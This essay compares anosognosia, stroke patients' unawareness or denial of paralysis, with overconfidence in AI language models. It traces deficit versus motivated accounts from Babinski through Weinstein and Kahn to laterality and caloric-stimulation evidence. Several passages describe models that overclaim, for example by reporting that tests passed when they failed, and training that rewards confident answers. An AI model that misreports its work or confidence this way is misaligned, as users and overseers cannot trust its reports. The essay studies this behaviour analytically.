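# Motivated denial or cognitive deficit: explaining unawareness in patients and overconfidence in AI models

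## What do unawareness, denial and overclaiming mean?

Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own illness or disability after brain damage. Most research on it concerns stroke patients who do not acknowledge that an arm or a leg is paralysed. One of the early cases was a woman in Paris who had lost all movement on her left side. Her neurologist, Joseph Babinski, had to ask her more than once to raise her left arm. She finally said, "There, it's done," but the arm had not moved. Phelps (2014) adds in *Blind to Their Blindness*, a history of the diagnosis, that she still recognised her friends and family and could hold a normal conversation.

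Clinicians have disputed for a century what such an answer means. The patient may have lost the ability to detect that her arm was paralysed, or she may have known it at some level and found it unbearable. Most current accounts combine the two explanations. A similar uncertainty has arisen over AI language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which sometimes give wrong answers confidently or report finishing work they have not finished. They may lack accurate information about their own reliability, or they may have it and still produce confident answers because training rewarded confidence.

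### Babinski's two patients

Babinski presented the woman and a similar patient to the Société de Neurologie on 11 June 1914. Both had hemiplegia, paralysis of one side of the body caused by damage to the opposite side of the brain. Babinski (1914), in *Contribution to the study of the mental disorders in hemiplegia*, built the name anosognosia from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge". He wrote that the patients "ignorent ou paraissent ignorer" their paralysis, meaning that they are unaware of it or seem to be. Viader, in *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?*, sees a similar doubt about unawareness in a report from 1893, which said that a patient who could no longer make out anything did not want to admit his blindness. The Austrian psychiatrist Gabriel Anton described blind and deaf patients in the same decade as "mentally blind to their blindness",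 and so leaned towards the view that they were truly unaware.

Two simple explanations had to be ruled out before the condition could count as a disorder of its own. One was general loss of intellect. Babinski excluded patients with dementia, who might fail to notice their paralysis simply because they noticed little at all (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025, *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*). The exclusion was rough, since according to Phelps, Babinski conceded that he had not examined the two patients' mental functions as thoroughly as he wished and that those functions were perhaps not fully intact.

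The other explanation was pretence. Langer and Bogousslavsky write that Babinski ultimately concluded that the unawareness was not feigned. According to Viader and Phelps, he was less certain in 1914, when he raised the possibility that the patients were pretending, out of vanity or coquetry, and did not firmly reject it. He returned to the subject over the following decade, so the firmer conclusion may have come later. Babinski had discovered that stroking the sole of the foot makes the big toe bend upward when the nerve pathway for movement is damaged. This reflex could show that a paralysis was genuine, but he had no similar test for the unawareness.

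In the same talk, Babinski said that some of his hemiplegic patients knew they were paralysed but seemed to attach no importance to it. He called this indifference anosodiaphoria. Later neurologists disagreed over how much such patients really know. Cubelli (2017), in *Anosodiaphoria in a Simenon's character*, treats them as fully aware of the deficit, but also quotes Macdonald Critchley's 1957 view that their unconcern may show a poor grasp of what the paralysis means for their lives and their prognosis. A 2025 review, *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, places anosodiaphoria at the mild end of a range that runs up to severe unawareness. Whichever view is right, an indifferent patient answers correctly when a doctor asks whether the arm is paralysed, which Babinski's patient with anosognosia did not do.

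### Not knowing, not believing and not admitting

Clinicians often say that a patient "denies" her paralysis. This can mean that she says she isn't paralyzed, or that she refuses to accept a truth she half knows. Langer and Bogousslavsky distinguish several states that the word can describe.

A patient may not know that her arm fails to move because she has had no sign of it. Or she may have heard the diagnosis and not believe it. Babinski's patient seems at least to have disbelieved hers. When she overheard doctors discussing electrical treatment for her limbs, she objected, "It is not as if I am paralyzed." A patient may also be aware of the limitation but not admit it to the examiner. Langer and Bogousslavsky cite such cases, as well as patients who acknowledge the paralysis but do not appreciate what it stops them from doing. A patient's acknowledgment therefore does not establish how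 much she knows.

The usual bedside tests do not separate these states. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) describes a widely used scale from 0 to 3. A patient scores 0 for mentioning the paralysis when asked a general question about complaints, 1 for reporting it when asked about the strength of the limbs, 2 for acknowledging it only after the examiner has demonstrated it, and 3 for never acknowledging it. A study of stroke patients, *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect*, includes a man who scored 3 and could not understand why nobody helped him to get up and walk. When the doctor asked whether he could move his left hand, he took hold of it with his right hand and shook it vigorously. His score shows that he did not acknowledge the paralysis, but it does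 not show whether he did not know about it, did not believe it or would not admit it. Low scores can also mislead, since a fully aware patient may not mention the arm because pain seems more pressing. Published rates of anosognosia for hemiplegia range from 15% to 54.1%, depending on how examiners test for it.

Explanations of the condition differ over which of these states is basic. On a deficit account, the person fails to acknowledge the fact because brain damage has impaired a process needed to detect or believe it, while on a motivated account, they fail because acknowledging it would be painful. A mixed account combines damaged detection or belief revision with emotion or motive. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, traces both the deficit and motivated accounts to Babinski, who hinted that unawareness might protect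 the patient. A motivated account does not require the person to feign unawareness by hiding a truth they know, because pain might keep them from forming the belief at all.

### Overclaiming, calibration and discrimination

A language model overclaims when it claims more knowledge, ability or success than it has. It may give a date it has no basis for, accept a task it cannot do, or report that a program passed its tests when it failed them. The alternative is abstention, which means declining the question or task, for example by saying "I don't know".

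When a model attaches a percentage to each answer, researchers can compare its stated confidence with its accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, define overconfidence as average stated confidence minus the proportion of answers that are right. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it makes at 80% confidence are true. Discrimination is how much higher its confidence is on correct answers than on wrong ones. A model can have perfect calibration and no discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

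| Model | Confidence on the 60 right answers | Confidence on the 40 wrong answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 30 points | None |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | None |
| C | 95% | 85% | 91% | 31 points | Complete |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages are useless for deciding which answers to trust. Model C is slightly more overconfident than A, yet a user who discards every answer to which it gives less than 90% keeps exactly the correct ones. C's percentages are far too high, but they still contain information about its errors.

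One suspected cause of overclaiming is preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much raters would like a given answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model, usually with a penalty for changing it too much. No step compares what the model states with what its own information supports, so if raters like assured answers and cannot always check them, the process will favour assurance whether or not the answer is right.

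Overconfidence alone does not show that such pressure was present. Michael and colleagues describe an explanation of human overconfidence that needs no motive. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it will fall too little when questions get harder and rise too little when they get easier. The person then looks overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Other explanations do appeal to motive, so psychologists face a dispute similar to the neurologists'.

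### Four sources of a false self-report

A false statement about oneself, whether it comes from a patient or from a model, could arise in at least four ways.

The person or model may have no accurate internal signal of the failure. A stroke may have destroyed a person's ability to feel that an arm has stayed still, or to compare the movement they intended with what the arm did. A model's internal activity may contain nothing that distinguishes the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. The person then reports by default that the arm works as it always did, and the model answers in its usual confident tone.

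In a readout failure, a system has information about its own state, but that information does not reach its report. Beccherle and colleagues describe patients who deny their paralysis in words but act as if they know they cannot move the arm. A readout failure would produce this pattern, but so would unwillingness to admit the paralysis. The counterpart in a model would be an answer that gives no hint of an error, even though a researcher could predict the error from the model's internal activity.

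A report is biased when the signal is available but the report departs from it because of an incentive. For a patient, the incentive might be to escape distress or embarrassment. For a model, it is to do whatever training rewarded or whatever the instructions say will earn marks. Using the word "incentive" here does not imply that the model has feelings.

Finally, incentives may have distorted the self-estimate itself, so that the report accurately reflects an estimate that is already wrong. A patient who could not bear to be paralysed might come to believe sincerely that the arm works. Preference training might likewise inflate the internal estimate on which a model's stated confidence depends, as well as change its phrasing. "Motivated" could describe either a distorted estimate or a biased report, and using one word for both causes much of the difficulty in the disputes about patients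 and models.

These sources predict different results when an experimenter changes the circumstances of the report.

| Source | A false claim costs more | Emotional tone changes | Manner of questioning changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accurate signal | Perhaps more caution, spread evenly over true and false claims | No gain in accuracy | No gain, unless the question supplies new evidence |
| Readout failure | Little change | Little change, unless emotion affects access to the signal | Gain, if the new question uses a route that still works |
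| Biased report | More admissions, mainly where the claim was false | Gain, if admitting now hurts or displeases less | Gain, if the question allows an admission without loss |
| Distorted self-estimate | Little immediate change | Possible gain in a patient, if the threat was keeping the estimate distorted; little in a model | Little immediate change |

The entries on penalties need some care, because a speaker with no self-knowledge can still respond to a penalty. Suppose two models both behave like Model A above, stating 90% confidence on every question and getting 60 of 100 right. One has no signal about its errors. The other has an accurate signal but states 90% throughout because confident answers earned rewards. Their results on the original test are identical. Now the examiner deducts heavily for wrong answers and allows abstention, and each model abstains on 40 questions. The model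 without a signal abstains at random, so on average it withdraws 24 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and is still right on only 60% of the rest. The other withdraws the 40 wrong answers and is right on all the rest. Both models abstain equally often, but only the second has shown that it could tell which answers were wrong. Similarly, a patient who starts to say "I can't" about both arms has become more cautious without becoming more aware.

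A distorted self-estimate is harder to distinguish from a missing signal, because increasing the penalty for false claims does little to correct either. The direction of the errors helps somewhat. If reward or distress has distorted an estimate, its errors should lean towards whatever was rewarding or comfortable, and it should be fairly accurate on matters where nothing was at stake. Noise alone produces errors in both directions. A distorted estimate should also gradually become accurate again if an experimenter changes what is rewarded and trains the model further. But further training might instead create a signal where none existed, so the improvement would not show which problem the model had.

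These tests all share a weakness. Higher stakes can make a person or a model check more carefully, and a change of tone can wake a drowsy patient or distract an alert one. Any gain in accuracy might therefore come from new evidence or closer attention, without the speaker becoming more willing to admit a problem. The sources can also combine in one speaker. A faint sense that something is wrong with an arm is easier to override than a clear one, so damage to the signal may increase the influence of motive.

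## Why did clinicians think patients deny paralysis to protect themselves?

The idea that unawareness might protect the patient is as old as the diagnosis. One of Babinski's two patients had dreaded paralysis for several years but seemed unaware of it when it came. Gainotti writes that "some" of Babinski's patients had this fear, but the sentence that Phelps quotes from the 1914 talk is about one woman. According to Langer and Bogousslavsky, Babinski also reported that the families thought the unawareness providential and wanted the doctors to leave their relatives in peace.

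Neither remark gives much support to a defensive theory. Many people fear a stroke, and some of them will have one and not recognise it, whether or not the fear contributed. The families were describing an effect of the unawareness: it spared the patient distress. Someone who sleeps through a thunderstorm is also spared a fright, but didn't fall asleep to avoid it. For a defensive theory to be correct, the threat of distress must help produce or maintain the unawareness.

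### Schilder's organic repression

Paul Schilder, a Viennese psychiatrist who had worked under Gabriel Anton and belonged to Freud's psychoanalytic society, proposed such a theory in 1923. He argued that a brain lesion alone could never explain why a patient failed to perceive an illness. Patients turned their eyes and head away from the affected side of the body, and Schilder thought they turned their attention away too. He attributed this to a latent "wish not to know". He called the process organic repression, and held that it required both a damaged brain and a tendency to push the painful fact aside.

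Schilder used the term "repression" more loosely than Freud did. As Phelps explains, he thought that an experience could recede into the background of awareness but never disappear from the mind. He connected this with the body schema, a term that British neurologists had introduced in 1911 for a person's continually changing sense of how the body is placed and moving. The paralysed arm would still be part of that sense even if the patient never attended to it. Schilder's account was therefore already a mix of the psychological and the bodily, and Langer and Bogousslavsky stress the bodily side, quoting him on an "instinctive urge to overlook" the paralysed side.

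Schilder's first detailed case, published with Heinz Hartmann, was a young woman called Hermine H., who had hit her head in a bicycle accident in 1924. She denied having fallen and said that she was lying on somebody's camp bed, with her head wrapped because she had washed her hair. Schilder held up a mirror and asked whether she could see a bandage. She said it was a towel. When the doctors pressed her, she said that "under the bandage is a small hand towel." Schilder and Hartmann thought her use of the word "bandage" showed that she knew about the injury and was determined to keep the knowledge from herself.

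That interpretation relies too heavily on one word, which Schilder had just used in his own question. She may only have repeated it. She was also still recovering consciousness, and a person in that state can use a word correctly in one sentence and lose track of what it implies in the next. Her injury was a head wound, so the case could at most illustrate how organic repression might work in a paralysed patient.

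The philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty later gave the clearest statement of a more general argument for hidden knowledge. He reasoned that a patient who consistently ignores his paralysed arm must in some sense know where it is, or he could not avoid it so reliably. But people can consistently overlook something without knowing where it is, as everyone does with the blind spot in each eye. If a stroke has removed the signals from an arm, the patient may overlook the arm just as effortlessly.

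### Weinstein and Kahn's theory

Schilder emigrated to the United States, as did Kurt Goldstein, a neurologist who had treated brain-injured soldiers in Frankfurt and thought unawareness was a way of coping. Their work influenced Edwin Weinstein, a neuropsychiatrist at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Weinstein and the psychologist Robert Kahn developed the fullest version of the defensive theory in papers from 1950 onward and in a 1955 book, *Denial of Illness*.

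One of their patients was F.M., a woman of 38 with a tumour in the right temporal lobe. Surgery left her with a completely paralysed left arm and a very weak left leg. She denied that anything was wrong with either limb or that she had had an operation. When Weinstein asked her to raise her left arm, she moved her left leg, and when he pointed this out, she asked what the difference was. He lifted the arm in front of her face, and she said it was his. About ten days after the operation she admitted that the arm was weak, but she still denied the surgery. Weinstein added that before coming to hospital she had been terrified of an operation because she thought it would make her "soft brained" and she would end up in an asylum.

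F.M. was one of 22 patients in the 1950 paper. In Phelps's reconstruction, the theory that Weinstein and Kahn built on such cases starts from what illness meant to the patient. They argued that some people saw health and work as moral values. For these people, being ill was a disgrace and cost them standing with others. A paralysed arm threatened their sense of worth as well as their ability to dress or cook.

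These people had also been denying weakness for most of their lives. They kept busy, put off going to the doctor and felt guilty about any imperfection. Weinstein and Kahn thought that everyone has some motive to deny illness, but that in these patients denial had become a habitual way of dealing with trouble, which continued after the brain damage.

A proud, hard-working person who breaks a leg does not usually insist that the leg is fine. Weinstein and Kahn thought that patients who denied their paralysis differed because their brains were damaged. In their view, a tumour did not cause the denial, but it created a new "milieu of brain function" in which a person could maintain a denial that would otherwise collapse. They did not think the location of the damage mattered much. Weinstein had accepted the psychologist Karl Lashley's view that the higher mental functions have no fixed place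 in the cortex.

Some support for this step came from the war. As an army psychiatrist, Weinstein had seen soldiers with what doctors called old sergeant syndrome, who insisted that nothing was wrong with them even when they could no longer walk. Some eventually admitted that something was wrong, but often denied it again after Weinstein injected them with sodium amytal, a barbiturate sedative. The soldier's personality and injury were the same before and after the injection, so the change in his brain must have made the denial possible again. But a heavy sedative also clouds memory and attention, and a soldier who has lost track of his condition will fall back on the assumption that he is well, so the injection cannot show that a wish to be well caused the denial.

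Weinstein and Kahn also believed that a patient who could not state the disability outright would express it indirectly, through jokes, odd names or complaints about something else. One patient called a paralysed limb a "dummy", and another called theirs an old piece of equipment. F.M. referred to the hospital as "Mount Cyanide" and accused the nurses of poisoning her. She said she had "a cancer" and joked about the bulge on her head, but refused to accept that anyone had operated on it. Weinstein and Kahn thought that patients who said the hospital was closer to home than it was, or called it a restaurant, were also keeping the illness at a distance.

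Weinstein and Kahn, as quoted by Gainotti, defined denial as a "form of social behavior" by which the patient adapts to the stress of disability. This covered much more than Babinski's anosognosia. Their patients denied operations, incontinence, impotence and burns as well as paralysis, and they concluded that denial never occurred on its own. They also recognised "implicit" denial in patients who were withdrawn or depressed, or who would not cooperate in physical therapy.

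This breadth weakens the theory. If patients are in denial whether they say the arm is fine, joke about it, or lie in bed refusing treatment, it is hard to describe a patient who simply doesn't know. Weinstein and Kahn even wrote that a patient's unawareness itself indicated a "very definite awareness" of what the disability implied. A patient's behavior can't be used to test for hidden knowledge if any behavior would count as evidence of it.

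Babinski had tried to exclude patients whose intellect was failing in general, whereas F.M. mistook a leg for an arm, thought her own arm belonged to the doctor, and made sexual advances to a nurse. Weinstein and Kahn complained that doctors dismissed such patients as confused, and they may have been right that the confusion had a pattern. Even so, a theory based on people with such widespread disturbances may not apply to someone who is lucid about everything except a paralysed arm.

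### What the relatives remembered

The theory's claim that these patients had a habit of denying weakness could be checked by asking people who had known them before the illness. Weinstein and Kahn did this with questionnaires and interviews for relatives, friends and co-workers, who described the deniers as compulsive, rigid, worrisome, over-conscientious and domineering. In *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Formica, De Salvo and colleagues (2022) summarise evidence that, before they fell ill, patients with anosognosia had used denial to cope more often than patients who were aware of their deficits.

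This was a sensible test because it went beyond interpreting bedside remarks and could have failed, since relatives might have described the two groups in the same way. But all the descriptions were retrospective. A wife who has spent a week listening to her husband insist that his paralyzed arm works will find it easy to remember other times he made light of things. Suppose half the patients in each group really had tended to play down illness. If hindsight leads the deniers' families to misremember a third of the other patients as having done so, they will report the habit in two-thirds of their patients, against half in the comparison group, and the difference will come entirely from the families' memories. An interviewer who knows which patients are deniers and what the theory predicts can unintentionally widen the difference.

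The "earlier" personality is also hard to date. Formica and colleagues refer to stroke patients, but all 24 patients in Weinstein and Kahn's 1949 talk had brain tumours, which can alter behaviour long before they are diagnosed. F.M. had complained of dizziness and pressure in her head for over a year, which her husband put down to emotional tension. He described her as having been compulsive and worrisome, which fits the theory. But in recent weeks, before the operation and the paralysis, she had become forgetful and easy-going, and he had found their small child playing with razor blades while she looked on. A wish to protect her self-esteem does not explain this loss of concern, which extended to her child's safety.

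Even accurate memories would not show whether an old habit of denying illness caused the unawareness. People who put off going to the doctor may arrive with larger tumours, and the more extensive damage could then produce the unawareness. In that case the habit would predict unawareness without being the motive for it. Or the habit may affect only how patients talk. If two patients both lack any signal that an arm is paralysed, the one who has always hated fuss will probably dismiss the question more firmly, and an examiner will rate that patient's denial as more severe.

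Phelps also criticizes the method for neglecting the individual. Weinstein and Kahn used checklists to sort hundreds of cases into personality types, but published very little about any one patient's life. F.M.'s remark about the asylum is among the few biographical details they gave. It is suggestive, because the operation she had dreaded was what she denied longest. But to know whether patients deny what they most feared, researchers would need to record the fears of a series of patients in advance, including those who later acknowledged everything. The interviews with relatives can justify such a study but cannot replace it. Later researchers who looked for a distinctive personality in these patients mostly failed to find one.

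### Denial in people with intact brains

The defensive theory also seemed plausible because people without brain damage deny being ill too. Covino, Stern and Stern (2011), in *Denial of Cardiac Illness*, describe a man of 50 who developed chest pain while driving home from a ski trip. The pain spread to his jaw and left arm, and he became dizzy and drenched in sweat. His wife drove him to hospital, where a heart tracing showed a large heart attack. He insisted that he was fit and could not be having one. He refused to wear a hospital gown, but he let the doctors open the blocked artery while he was in his street clothes. Over three days in the cardiac unit, his denial lessened and his anxiety grew, until he could talk about his fear of becoming disabled.

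A defensive theory predicts that the man's anxiety would rise as his denial gave way. But we would also expect his anxiety to rise if he were gradually taking in bad news, so a single case cannot show which explanation is right. Larger studies show that denial has consequences. Heart patients with high denial scores took longer to reach hospital, arriving more than 130 minutes after their pain began. Patients who denied a first heart attack were also less willing to join a rehabilitation programme.

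Whether denial helps or harms seems to depend on when it happens. Langer and Bogousslavsky cite a study of seriously ill patients, including people with heart disease and lung cancer, which concluded that denial protected them from frustration and despair. Another study concluded that denial was adaptive for cardiac patients during acute recovery but maladaptive later. Covino and colleagues suggest that denial may reduce anxiety and the release of stress hormones in the short term, but later leads people to avoid exercise and other things that would keep them well. Denial can't be helpful in the first hour after the pain begins, because treatment does the most good then and a patient who denies the symptoms may not seek it. It seems to be useful once other people have taken charge and the patient has little to do but rest.

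These studies do not all measure the same thing. In a well-known 1968 study of a coronary care unit, Thomas Hackett and his colleagues classed patients as "major" deniers if they said emphatically that they had felt no fear at any time in hospital. Such a patient might fully accept the diagnosis, and might even have felt no fear, in which case he resembles Babinski's indifferent patients more than those who said they could move. Researchers studying breast cancer asked women whether they understood why they had had an operation, whom they had talked to about it and how they saw the future, and then rated the recorded answers for denial. A woman could answer the first question badly because her surgeon had explained very little.

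Despite these problems, it is hard to dispute that people sometimes keep a frightening illness out of mind, even without a brain lesion. A similar motive could therefore be at work in some people with paralysis, but showing that it is depends on what the patient perceives. *Practical Psychiatry in Medicine Part 3* (1977), an article for family doctors, describes the defensive sequence as perception of a symptom, then anxiety, then denial. The man on the ski trip certainly felt his chest pain. The two sides dispute whether a patient with anosognosia perceives that the arm has failed to move, and evidence from heart patients can't settle that question.

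Chest pain is also easier to explain away than paralysis. Someone who wants to believe they are well can put chest pain down to indigestion or a pulled muscle, but an arm that stays on the blanket when its owner tries to lift it leaves much less room for a hopeful interpretation. If patients still insist that the arm moved, either their motive is extraordinarily strong or the brain damage has removed or weakened the evidence that it didn't. Weinstein and Kahn accepted that brain damage had to contribute, but they said little about how.

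Ordinary denial and anosognosia may be separate even within the same group of patients. Langer and Bogousslavsky report that researchers who observed denying behaviour in people with recent strokes found that it was independent of anosognosia. Patients who showed the behaviour tended to be less afraid at the time and more depressed later, which broadly fits the heart studies. Some stroke patients, then, do seem to defend themselves against what has happened to them. But if anosognosia were just an extreme form of that defence, the two should have appeared together.

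### Weinstein's revision

Langer and Bogousslavsky write that explanations based on emotional denial dominated the field for more than three decades. Phelps, however, finds that other researchers cited Weinstein and Kahn hundreds of times but criticised them more often than praised them, and that some blamed them for drawing attention away from anatomy.

Weinstein changed his mind about the anatomy. He and a colleague, Friedland, acknowledged that purely motivational theories could not adequately explain why anosognosia follows damage to the right side of the brain more often than the left. If denial were mainly a response to a threat to self-worth, a paralysed right arm should provoke at least as much of it as a paralysed left one, since most people depend more on the right hand. In his revised account, as Langer and Bogousslavsky describe it, disrupted connections within the brain led to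 the unawareness and also reduced the patient's grasp of the disability's emotional meaning. Weinstein kept the symbolic language in the theory, but now described it as a set of metaphors for an "inner" reality, which developed alongside the effects of the disconnection.

The revision gave brain damage a specific role in denial, whereas the earlier theory had treated it as a general condition that allowed denial to occur. The revision also weakened the motive for denial. In the original theory, patients denied their paralysis because they could not bear what it meant, but a patient whose damaged brain no longer registers that meaning has less to defend against. Later defenders of a motivated account proposed instead that the damage impairs the regulation of emotion, which makes bad news harder to tolerate.

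## Which neurological findings count against a purely motivated account?

In 1991 the Italian neuropsychologists Edoardo Bisiach and Giuliano Geminiani published a critique of the defensive theory that helped turn researchers towards deficit accounts. The philosopher Andrew Sims, in *Can Anosognosia for Hemiplegia be Explained as Motivated Self-Deception?*, singles out two of their objections: the theory could not explain the anatomy of the condition, or why a patient who denies a paralysis may admit to another disability, such as blindness. Other researchers have added objections based on the course of the illness and on experiments. Pia and Berti (2015), in *Anosognosia*, list four findings that they think a psychological reaction cannot explain, and Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, give an overlapping list.

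These objections apply to the view that the brain could still recognise that the arm is paralysed, and that only the wish not to know prevents the patient from being aware of it. Hardly anyone held the theory in that form, since Schilder, Weinstein and Kahn all thought that brain damage had to contribute. But the evidence also bears on Weinstein and Kahn's claims that the location of the damage mattered little, that denial never occurred on its own, and that it continued a lifelong habit.

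### The side of the damage

In Copenhagen, Pedersen and colleagues gave a standard questionnaire to 566 consecutive patients with acute stroke. They found anosognosia in 36% of those with right-hemisphere damage and 9% of those with left-hemisphere damage, according to Azouvi and Peskine (2012), in *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke*. Stone and colleagues, who saw 171 patients two or three days after a stroke, found rates of 28% and 5%. Appelros and colleagues found a narrower gap, with anosognosia in 26 of 126 patients with right-sided damage (21%) and 19 of 146 with left-sided damage (13%). A difference of that size could be due to chance.

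Weinstein eventually accepted that motive alone could not explain this difference. But the figures may be misleading. In most people the left hemisphere handles language, so a stroke there that paralyses the right arm often damages speech or comprehension too. Researchers usually test awareness by interview, and they leave out patients who can't understand or answer the questions. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* covers 25 studies with 640 patients who had left-hemisphere damage. Of these, 145 went untested, almost all because of language problems. Those patients probably had some of the largest strokes, which are the most likely to cause unawareness.

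In Stone's study, the researchers tested 56 of the 102 patients with left-sided damage and found three who were unaware. For the overall rate in this group to match the 28% among patients with right-sided damage, 26 of the 46 untested patients would also have to have been unaware. That is more than half, or twice the rate among the right-damaged patients. This is possible, but only if unawareness is exceptionally common in patients with language problems.

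Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2009), in *Anosognosia for motor impairment following left brain damage*, looked for the missing cases with a test that depends less on language. Patients see drawings of everyday actions that need both hands and mark on a visual scale how well they could do each one. A few check questions identify patients who have not understood. Of 42 patients with left-sided damage, only 20 could take a conventional interview, and two of those (10%) were unaware. The visual test gave usable results for 30 patients, and 12 of them (40%) were unaware.

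This is good evidence that interviews miss cases, but it doesn't establish that damage to either hemisphere causes unawareness equally often. Part of the increase could come from the test's content, because interviewers ask about movement in general, and a patient who admits that his arm is weak may still think he can tie a knot. The same test might therefore find more unawareness after right-sided damage too. The 40% also can't be compared directly with the Copenhagen figures, because Cocchini's patients were on average ten weeks past their strokes. A later study gave the visual test to 28 patients with left-sided damage and found that only five (18%) were unaware. To measure the difference between the hemispheres, researchers would have to give the test to patients with damage on either side, at the same interval after the stroke.

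Some researchers think the left-sided cases occur in patients whose brains are organised the other way round, but this is unlikely to explain most of them. Baier and colleagues described a right-handed woman who denied a severe weakness of her right side. She had a large left-sided stroke but no language problems, and a brain scan during a language task showed activity in her right hemisphere. If most cases were like hers, unawareness would follow damage to particular functions, wherever they were in the brain, which would strengthen the anatomical objection. But such reversal is more common in left-handed people, and Pedersen and colleagues found that 95% of patients with left-sided damage were right-handed, whether or not they had anosognosia. This evidence is indirect, because handedness is only a rough guide to how a brain is organised.

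### Putting one hemisphere to sleep

Before some epilepsy operations, doctors inject a barbiturate into the carotid artery on one side of the neck to find out which hemisphere handles the patient's language and memory. The drug suppresses the hemisphere on that side and paralyses the opposite arm and leg for a few minutes. Researchers can study unawareness in people who have not had a stroke by asking these patients about the paralysed arm.

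Adair and colleagues did this. Azouvi and Peskine report that 30 of 31 people denied a left-sided weakness after an injection on the right, while 15 of 31 denied a right-sided weakness after an injection on the left. The results were similar whether the researchers asked during the procedure or afterwards, so forgetting alone cannot explain the denials. Doctors often test both hemispheres in the same patient. If the same 31 people had both injections, at least 15 of them denied the weakness on the left and acknowledged it on the right, although their character and fears were the same each time.

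Weinstein and Kahn thought that only people with a long habit of denying weakness would deny a paralysis, so the denial by 30 out of 31 people counts more strongly against their theory than the difference between the sides does. The threat was also small, since the weakness was a known effect of a drug and would soon wear off. Pia and Berti add that the denial appears immediately after the injection, which leaves little time for a psychological defence to develop.

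Other studies make it hard to say how large the difference between the hemispheres is. In the experiments covered by the review of left-sided cases, between 66% and 100% of people were unaware of their weakness after right injections, and between 0% and 86% after left ones. In the earliest experiment, by Gilmore and colleagues, all eight patients remembered the weakness after a left injection and none did after a right one. Later studies found rates of unawareness of 94% after right injections and 86% after left ones, 80% and 59%, and, in one case, 66% for both. None found more unawareness after left injections.

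An injection on the left usually stops the patient from speaking normally, so the examiner may have to wait for a clear answer, and by then the patient may have noticed that the arm is weak. That would make the measured rates of denial after left-sided injections too low. The results also may not carry over to someone who denies a paralysis for weeks, because a person whose hemisphere has just shut down is in an unusual state. Still, a theory that attributes denial to the painful meaning of a paralysis has to explain why so many people deny a weakness that will last only minutes, whichever side it is on.

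### Denying one disability and admitting another

Stroke patients often have several disabilities at once and may be aware of only some of them. One of Babinski's patients complained of an old vein inflammation but never of her paralysis. Azouvi and Peskine describe patients who deny weakness but are fully aware of problems with language or vision, and others who admit weakness in the leg but not in the arm. In a French study of 206 people with damage to the right side of the brain, 46% were unaware of a visual impairment and only 17% of a paralysis, and the two kinds of unawareness were only weakly correlated. Marcel and colleagues found that unawareness of paralysis and unawareness of lost sensation could each occur without the other.

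Pia and Berti argue that a psychological reaction should not be limited to one disability when the patient has others that are just as serious. The patients who admit to a weak leg but deny a useless arm are a good example, because a leg that can't bear weight stops a person from walking, which is hardly less frightening than losing the use of an arm.

A supporter of the defensive theory could reply that patients fear some losses more than others. A violinist, for example, might find the loss of an arm harder to bear than the loss of a leg. Babinski's patient fits the theory quite well, because an old phlebitis gave her a harmless reason for being in bed. But this reply can explain any pattern of denial, since whichever disability a patient denies can be called the one that mattered most to her. To test it, researchers would have to find out what patients value before asking which disabilities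 they acknowledge, preferably from people who don't know how the patients answer.

Selective unawareness is also a problem for deficit accounts that appeal to general confusion or a lost ability to reason about evidence. A patient with either deficit should overlook a blind half of the visual field as readily as a paralysed arm. The pattern therefore suggests a fault specific to the arm, although a broader one might also contribute. Selective unawareness also contradicts Weinstein and Kahn's claim that denial never occurs on its own.

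### Cold water in the ear

Doctors can stimulate the balance organs by running cold water into the outer ear. When they do this to the left ear of a patient who denies a left-sided paralysis, the patient sometimes admits it at once. Pia and Berti write that the patient denies the paralysis again after a few minutes. Since nobody has comforted the patient or changed what the paralysis means, they conclude that the denial can't be a psychological reaction, which "should not be influenced by a physiological manipulation".

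That premise is too strong, because alcohol and sedatives are physiological manipulations that change what people are willing to face and say. If a wish depends on the brain, altering the brain's activity could weaken the wish or make the bad news easier to bear for a few minutes.

The other changes that accompany the remission are more informative. Many of these patients also have neglect, a failure to attend to one side of the body or the surrounding space, and Beschin (2012) refers to cases in which cold water improved both neglect and awareness of the paralysis. *Remission of anosognosia for right hemiplegia and neglect after caloric vestibular stimulation* describes G.B., an ambidextrous patient who was completely paralysed on the right side after a large stroke on the left side of the brain, but denied the paralysis. G.B.'s score for unawareness on the usual bedside scale fell from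 3 before the stimulation to 0 afterwards. The neglect also improved, but G.B.'s problems with language and skilled movements did not change. The improvement in awareness lasted two days, much longer than usual.

A general increase in alertness would probably have improved more than neglect and awareness. The simplest explanation is that the stimulation changed how the brain represented the affected side, so that G.B. could notice the paralysis. A purely motivated account would need to explain why cold water would both reduce a wish not to know and help G.B. attend to the right side of space. But the evidence comes from a few cases and doesn't rule out a contribution from emotion. We also don't know whether G.B. discovered the paralysis during the stimulation or gained access to something the brain had already registered. A simple loss of all information from the arm is hard to reconcile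 with such a quick recovery, unless G.B. learned of the paralysis another way, such as by looking.

### Nerve injuries and the passage of time

Damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord can also paralyse a limb. Patients with this damage face much the same loss as stroke patients, yet Vocat and colleagues write that they almost never develop anosognosia. The two groups have a similar motive for denial but differ in the state of their brains. The comparison is imperfect because some nerve disorders develop over days, which gives patients time to get used to the weakness. But the difference in how often anosognosia occurs is so large that the threat of paralysis can't produce it alone.

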